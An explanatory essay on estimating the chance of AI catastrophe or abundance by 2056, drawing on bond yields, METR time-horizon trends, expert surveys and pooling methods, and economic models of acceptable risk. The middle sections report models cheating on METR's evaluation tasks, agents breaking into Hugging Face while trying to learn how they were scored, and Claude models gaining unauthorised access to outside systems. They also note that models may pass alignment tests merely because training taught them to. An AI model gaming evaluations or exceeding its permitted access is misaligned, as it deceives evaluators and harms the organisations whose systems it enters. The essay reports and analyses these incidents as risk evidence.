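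They also divided the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed. The forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation and suggests that investors respond to AI progress, though in the opposite direction to what the Ramsey rule predicts.

In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or post-scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. If expected growth fell, investors now expect AI to eliminate most of the growth they previously expected. If the probability of an extreme outcome fell, investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over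 thirty years, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Neither is believable, so the simple model is probably missing something.

The people who buy bonds may not be the people who would gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Shareholders become rich, while people who depend on wages fear for their jobs and put money into safe assets. If Maresca is right, low yields are not evidence against explosive growth.

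Another explanation is that investors expect faster growth to bring in more tax, which would make American debt safer and allow the government to borrow more cheaply. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, therefore doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. But Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

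The effect may also depend on who can use the model. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that bond yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. These changes could partly cancel out, so an unchanged yield over several years would not show that investors had ignored AI.

### Betting on extinction, and borrowing for data centres

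Markets are usually accurate because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. An investor who expects explosive growth in the 2040s could borrow at today's low long-term rates, or bet that bond prices will fall. But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which might take fifteen years, and few fund managers can keep clients through fifteen years of losses.

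Betting on extinction is harder still, because nobody collects if it happens. Someone who expects it in 2045 can profit only if other investors become afraid earlier. Otherwise the best they can do is borrow and spend more beforehand, and banks limit how much an ordinary person can borrow without a plan to repay. A few worried people borrowing more would not move a market as large as the one for American government debt. The lack of a rise in yields is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about growth.

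Spending on data centres makes the level of interest rates harder to interpret. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts put the 2026 total at about double that. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argues that demand for capital on this scale pushes real rates up. So yields could rise because companies are borrowing to build, even if investors expected AI to be no more important than the internet. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which could let the central bank keep rates lower.

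The investment is also evidence of what the companies believe, because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match it. To account for spending projected up to 2027, Wachter and Wachter's model has to include a possible boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Executives are therefore betting far more on AI than bond yields suggest, but a 2.7-fold gain in one sector could pay for the data centres without bringing growth in the whole economy anywhere near 30%.

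## What current AI systems add to the evidence

Evaluators can test existing AI systems directly, so a thirty-year estimate can start from firmer evidence than opinion. Capability tests mainly help forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive, and cases in which the systems misbehaved are mainly evidence about what might happen afterwards.

### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

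P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks. This is why the 80% horizon that LEAP's panel forecast is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the results. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any job that takes two hours. The tasks also require no knowledge of a particular company or project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee.

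According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Less than three months later, its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve hours.

Since then, the models have become too capable for the test to measure well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as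 success.

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

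*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress since 2023 look faster than it was, but it can't explain the latest gains. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, already past the easy range, and the rise to twelve hours a year later is still a doubling about every hundred days.

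### From task length to dates

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the doubling time and the horizon that would count as a milestone:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone / present horizon)

Starting from twelve hours in February 2026, and counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000, the three doubling times give these dates:

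| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | Late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain, since METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the low end would delay every projected date by about five months, and starting from the high end would bring it forward by about eleven. A shift of that size would hardly change a probability estimate for 2056, though it matters a lot when planning for 2028.

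Forecasts of this kind can go out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, extrapolated the long-run trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year and raised the guess to 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had withdrawn the forecast as much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, has extrapolated the horizon to an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary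 from three working years to one. The second change was a judgement about how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed, since nobody has measured the right threshold.

Most other people with a public record of AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and several moved them later during 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives one reason for the later dates, which is that very fast progress had looked possible that year but the actual pace was only about 50% above the historical rate. In early 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Forecasters who revise this often are paying attention to evidence, but a median that can move by a year or more within months should not carry much weight by itself.

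### The November forecast

In November the AI Futures Project made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

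All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would do better using only AI researchers than using the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on data from one company, so a single error could shift them all. When an observation appears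 that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model or the observation may be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

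Even if such AI arrives several years later than the November forecast, most of the thirty years will remain for its consequences to unfold. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of such AI by 2056 from 50% to 90%, and their estimate of the risk after it arrives stays the same, their probability of an AI catastrophe rises by a factor of 1.8.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they call it transformative. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Even if AI designs a new drug in a week, for example, the clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to speed up trials, and they criticise both those who assume that superintelligence will remove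 such obstacles and those who treat the obstacles as permanent.

They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. METR's November results show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

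The gap may come from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. This method is harder to use for choosing research directions, because nobody can tell within an hour whether a new direction was a good choice.

Whether AI's lag on open-ended work matters for 2056 depends on whether AI is improving more slowly there or is just further behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points. If the open-ended tasks AI can complete are a thousand times shorter than the software tasks it can complete, closing that gap would take ten doublings, or about six years at the old rate of one every seven months. If open-ended work has no such trend, because the training method doesn't suit it, the delay could last for decades.

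Slow institutions would hold back abundance more than catastrophe, since an AI system could break into a computer network without anyone adopting it first.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

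Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

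SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as a reason.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review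 was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report.

This reason offers little comfort about later systems because limited ability is the one protection that developers are working to remove. A simple calculation shows the effect:

P(catastrophe) = P(system tries) × P(it is able to succeed, if it tries) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries and is able)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would try to seize power, a 0.1% chance that it is able to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.005%. If a later system has a 60% chance of being able to seize power and nothing else changes, the risk is 3%, or 600 times as high. We would learn almost nothing about the second system from a good safety record with the first, because the first could hardly have caused a catastrophe anyway.

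Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests because training has taught them to pass them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, let alone thirty years.

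### How far an incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, if catastrophe is coming) / P(observation, if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19. If the Hugging Face break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the odds become 2 to 19, and the probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

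| Estimate before | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 20% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

People assign different likelihood ratios to the same incident because they disagree about how surprising it would be in a safe world. A worried observer sees agents that escape their restrictions to get a better score as an early form of what instrumental convergence predicts, and expects more capable agents to do more damage. A sceptic expects break-ins whenever companies train models to hack, remove their safeguards and accidentally leave a security gap. If such an incident had a 60% chance of happening even in a safe world, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the incident could raise a 5% estimate to at most about 8%.

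These failures could also lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, which would mean a likelihood ratio below 1. The companies found the failures, told the organisations affected and changed their procedures. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders now favour slower development. Clumsy, public failures may reassure someone who thinks the greatest danger is AI systems that behave perfectly until they can take control, because such failures give people time to respond. However, Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four cases, and companies can only correct the failures they notice.

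Anyone who raises their estimate after an incident should also have been ready to lower it if none had occurred. Suppose a break-in by the end of 2026 had an 80% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 40% chance otherwise. A break-in is then twice as likely in the first world, which would roughly double a 5% estimate. A year without one is a third as likely there (20% against 60%), which would have cut the same estimate to about 1.7%.

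Incidents that share a cause add less evidence than independent ones. If Anthropic's four cases were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 16, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 46%. But all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of configuration error. After the first case, the other three are not very surprising in either kind of world, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 2 than to 16.

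## Combining the evidence into a thirty-year probability

Suppose five well-informed people put the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2056 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is 19.2% and their median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* into odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 2.333)^(1/5) ≈ 0.050

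Odds of 0.050 correspond to a probability of 4.8%. The choice of method alone can therefore turn 5% into 19%.

### Which average to use

The 70% answer contributes 14 of the mean's 19.2 percentage points, and the mean would be 6.5% without it. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for cases where one forecaster has roughly the right model and nobody can tell which. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to have that model, there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 70%, and a sensible estimate has to include that chance.

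The mean also ensures that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 100%, if each expert's do. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each outcome a third, as symmetry requires. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

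The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more weight. This helps if a forecaster has strong evidence, but it is a serious weakness if they typed a tiny number to mean "no".

The geometric mean of odds also has an advantage in theory, because it gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose two forecasters say 1% and 20%, and agree that a new piece of evidence is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. With the arithmetic mean, they get 30% if they update first and 37% if they average first. With the geometric mean of odds, they get 20% either way. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a related result that, when experts start from the same prior beliefs, a weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities cannot, except in trivial cases, match what someone would conclude by treating the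 experts' opinions as evidence and applying Bayes' rule.

In practice, the mean has usually done worse. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric mean of odds and the median also beat the mean on Metaculus questions. But both sets of questions resolved fairly soon, and none resembled a unique event thirty years away.

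Some researchers recommend extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that an average is too cautious when experts have separate evidence, because their evidence should be added together. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined forecast is 2/3 if the forecasters share most of their information, but 4/5 if they share little.

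For a small risk, the direction of the adjustment depends on where the experts started. If two experts with separate evidence both moved from 1% to 5%, their combined evidence supports about 22%. If both fell from 20% to 5%, it supports about 1.1%. Automatically pushing 5% towards zero would be a mistake in the first case. AI forecasters also read many of the same papers and see the same test results. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that shared information reduces the need for extremizing and sometimes calls for the opposite adjustment.

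A reasonable rule for combining forecasts is to use the geometric mean of odds when the forecasters are well calibrated and have weighed all the evidence, the median when some answers look careless, and the mean when the forecasters rely on incompatible models. AI risk best fits the last case, and expected losses are proportional to probability, so the mean is usually the better guide to a decision. It should still appear beside the median, because the gap between the two shows how much a few high answers raise the mean.

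### Multiplying arrival by outcome

The simplest thirty-year calculation multiplies the chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2056 by the chance of each outcome if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP figures imply about a 48% chance of AGI by then. ESPAI gives about 49% for HLMI, adjusted for the fact that it has not arrived yet, and an unadjusted 23% for full automation of labour. The same adjustment would lower the second figure by a point or two.

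In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5%, and the mean was 9%. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 10% and the mean was 23%. Multiplying the means by 0.48, the probability based on LEAP's date, gives 4.3% for an extremely bad outcome and 11.0% for an extremely good one.

The table also includes a hypothetical safety researcher who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2056 and, if it arrives, a 25% chance of an extremely bad result and a 40% chance of an extremely good one. The 90% and 40% are invented, while the 25% matches the median in a February 2026 poll of leaders in existential risk work, although that poll covered all causes up to 2100.

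Every second row assumes that the outcome takes ten years to follow AI's arrival, so AI has to arrive by the end of 2046. The chances of arrival by that date are linear interpolations between published points on the LEAP and ESPAI curves, including those in Adamczewski's reanalysis. The safety researcher's 80% is also an assumption.

| Source of the arrival date | Chance of arrival in time | Extremely bad, from medians | Extremely bad, from means | Extremely good, from medians | Extremely good, from means |
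|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AGI | 48% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| With a ten-year lag | 33% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 49% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| With a ten-year lag | 43% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| ESPAI, full automation of labour | 23% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| With a ten-year lag | 16% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Imaginary safety researcher | 90% | 22.5% | – | 36% | – |
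| With a ten-year lag | 80% | 20% | – | 32% | – |

"Medians" and "means" here refer only to the outcome figures, since each source has a single arrival curve. The surveys imply a probability of about 1% to 4% for an extremely bad outcome and about 2% to 11% for an extremely good one. The safety researcher's figure for an extremely bad outcome is several times higher, mainly because of the 25% chance assigned to that outcome given arrival. Lowering that chance to 9% gives an overall figure of 8.1%, while lowering the 90% chance of arrival to 48% instead gives 12%.

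### What is wrong with these products

The first problem is that LEAP's date and ESPAI's outcomes refer to different kinds of AI. LEAP's AGI needs to do only desk work, so it might be less dangerous than ESPAI's HLMI, and it would be worse at physical work such as building houses.

Medians also do not multiply exactly. Suppose three people give AGI a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and give catastrophe a 30%, 1% and 5% chance if it does. Their overall estimates are 6%, 0.5% and 4.5%, with a median of 4.5%, but multiplying the two medians gives 2.5%. Means multiply correctly only if the two answers are uncorrelated across people. Here, the mean of the overall estimates is 3.7%, while the product of the means is 6.4%.

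Among the leaders polled in February 2026, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, though the correlation was weak (0.25). If ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern, the products of means in the table are too low rather than too high. An analyst could check this by multiplying each person's own figures in the anonymised answers before averaging.

The table's rows without a lag assume that long-run outcomes happen on the day AI arrives. A ten-year lag lowers LEAP's figures by nearly a third but ESPAI's HLMI figures by only about an eighth, because more of ESPAI's probability falls before 2046. The lag could also differ between the two outcomes. If catastrophe follows quickly but abundance takes ten years, LEAP's date and the mean outcome figures give 4.3% for the bad outcome and 7.6% for the good one.

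"Extremely good" is the weakest part of the calculation, because people could flourish without post-scarcity. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI can do every job. Using that estimate instead, with ESPAI's HLMI date and no lag, gives over 16%. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts saw only a one-in-ten chance of even 10% growth in advanced economies in 2050 under rapid AI progress. Growth of 10% is far from post-scarcity, so their answers suggest a probability of a few per cent at most.

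A more direct check on the catastrophe estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked LEAP's experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Their median answers imply a probability of about 2.4% by the end of 2056. Combining LEAP's arrival date with ESPAI's median gives the same figure, but the match is partly luck because the two estimates cover different events.

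ESPAI's separate extinction answers do not fit the same calculation, because those questions did not assume that HLMI arrives. Multiplying the answers by 48% would count the uncertainty about arrival twice.

### When experts and superforecasters disagree

Suppose AI experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 2.75% with the arithmetic mean and 1.6% with the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on how much weight the experts get, so a reader would have to give the superforecasters almost nine tenths of the weight to get below 1%.

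Neither group's track record justifies that much confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI, but those who remained were a selected group, because about half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The institute plans to use questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risk.

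Until then, roughly equal weights are a sensible starting point for someone with no special knowledge. The tournament's figures for the end of 2056 are about 5.8% for AI experts and 0.9% for superforecasters. Weighting them equally gives 3.4% using the mean, or 2.3% using the geometric mean of odds.

A reader who examines the forecasters' reasons can improve the estimate by weighting each group differently on different parts of the question. AI experts have an advantage in judging what AI will be able to do, while superforecasters may be better at judging how quickly governments and companies will react. LEAP's experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI, so those dates are no longer a good reason to prefer one group. Estimates based on a premise that has since proved false, such as the belief that AI could not do creative mathematics, also deserve less weight.

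Correlated errors limit how much a large group should count. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of independent estimates gives about 3.1 for the tournament's thirty or so AI experts and about 3.3 for the 2,704 people who answered ESPAI's question on outcomes. Weighting by headcount would give ESPAI ninety times as much influence, though its larger sample adds almost no information. It is better to give each group a single weight regardless of its size, and to lower that weight if its members' views come from the same sources as another group's.

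Averaging cannot remove an error that both groups share. Both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on mathematics tests, so an average of their forecasts would have underestimated it too. Correcting each group's estimate before combining them would fix this. If both groups gave AGI the same chance of arriving by 2056, raising that chance would increase their estimates of catastrophe by the same factor, and the gap between them would still be tenfold.

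### How much risk faster growth is worth

A 4% chance of catastrophe and an 11% chance of an extremely good outcome do not by themselves show whether to go ahead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by *g*, which he sets at 10%, and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

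δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. A 1% yearly risk then costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

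As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra goods. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should then use the AI for forty years, accepting a total risk of one in three for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

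The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 in Jones's figures, an average American life today has a value of 6 per year and a life with infinite consumption has a value of 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. Poorer people have more to gain, so they could accept more risk. At half the average American's consumption, *v* falls to 2.5 and a yearly risk of up to 4% would be acceptable, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

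Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, the greatest acceptable risk is

1/7 × 1/2 ≈ 7.1%

The 1/7 is the share of the ceiling that people still lack today. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway.

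Longer lives change the answer because their value has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of good years a third more valuable. That gain alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, and with infinite consumption the limit rises to 30.4%.

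### Putting both probabilities into the model

Jones assumes that AI brings the full benefits unless it kills everyone. ESPAI's respondents, on average, gave an extremely good outcome only 23%. Suppose that this outcome brings Jones's benefits, that an extremely bad outcome means extinction, and that everything in between leaves people as well off as they would have been without AI. If δ* is Jones's limit and *q* is the chance of the good outcome, the limit becomes

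*q* × δ* / (1 − δ*)

| Curvature of utility | Jones's limit, 10% growth | Jones's limit, 10% growth and longer lives | Limit if *q* is 23%, 10% growth | Limit if *q* is 23%, 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 12.4% | 30.7% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.4% | 8.3% |

These limits apply to the risk if society builds the AI. The thirty-year probability is lower because it includes futures in which nobody builds it. ESPAI's mean for the risk if AI is built is 9%. With γ at 2, that is far above the limit if AI only makes people richer, and just below it if AI also doubles their lifespans. With γ at 3, it is slightly above the limit even with doubled lifespans. ESPAI's medians are 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. With those figures, γ at 2 and longer lives, the limit is 4.1%, so the risk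 is too high. Using medians instead of means can therefore reverse the decision.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They model AI takeovers in which extinction comes either immediately or later, and find that if utility has a ceiling and society cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero, it may do best not to develop transformative AI at all. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total risk.

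Jones's treatment of death is open to dispute. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people, because each individual faces the same danger. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since it also prevents all future generations, and Jones acknowledges that this could lower the acceptable risk. But giving the future more weight does not always lower it in his model. When he discounts the future much less and AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk exceeds 90%, because future generations would live longer too. A result that extreme is a reason to distrust the model when the discount rate is close to zero.

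Delaying AI is also an option. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to allow a pause, and in its corrected code pausing is best under some assumptions. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, longer lives and a 9% extinction risk, waiting a year is about as bad as raising that risk by half a percentage point. A one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if safety research in that year lowers the risk by more than half a point.

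Spending money on safety is easier to justify than any of these gambles. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. It finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Suppose the thirty-year risk of extinction is only 2.4% and a safety programme would cut it by a tenth. At Jones's rate, that reduction is worth $24,000 to each American, or $800 a year for thirty years, which is a little under 1% of GDP per person.
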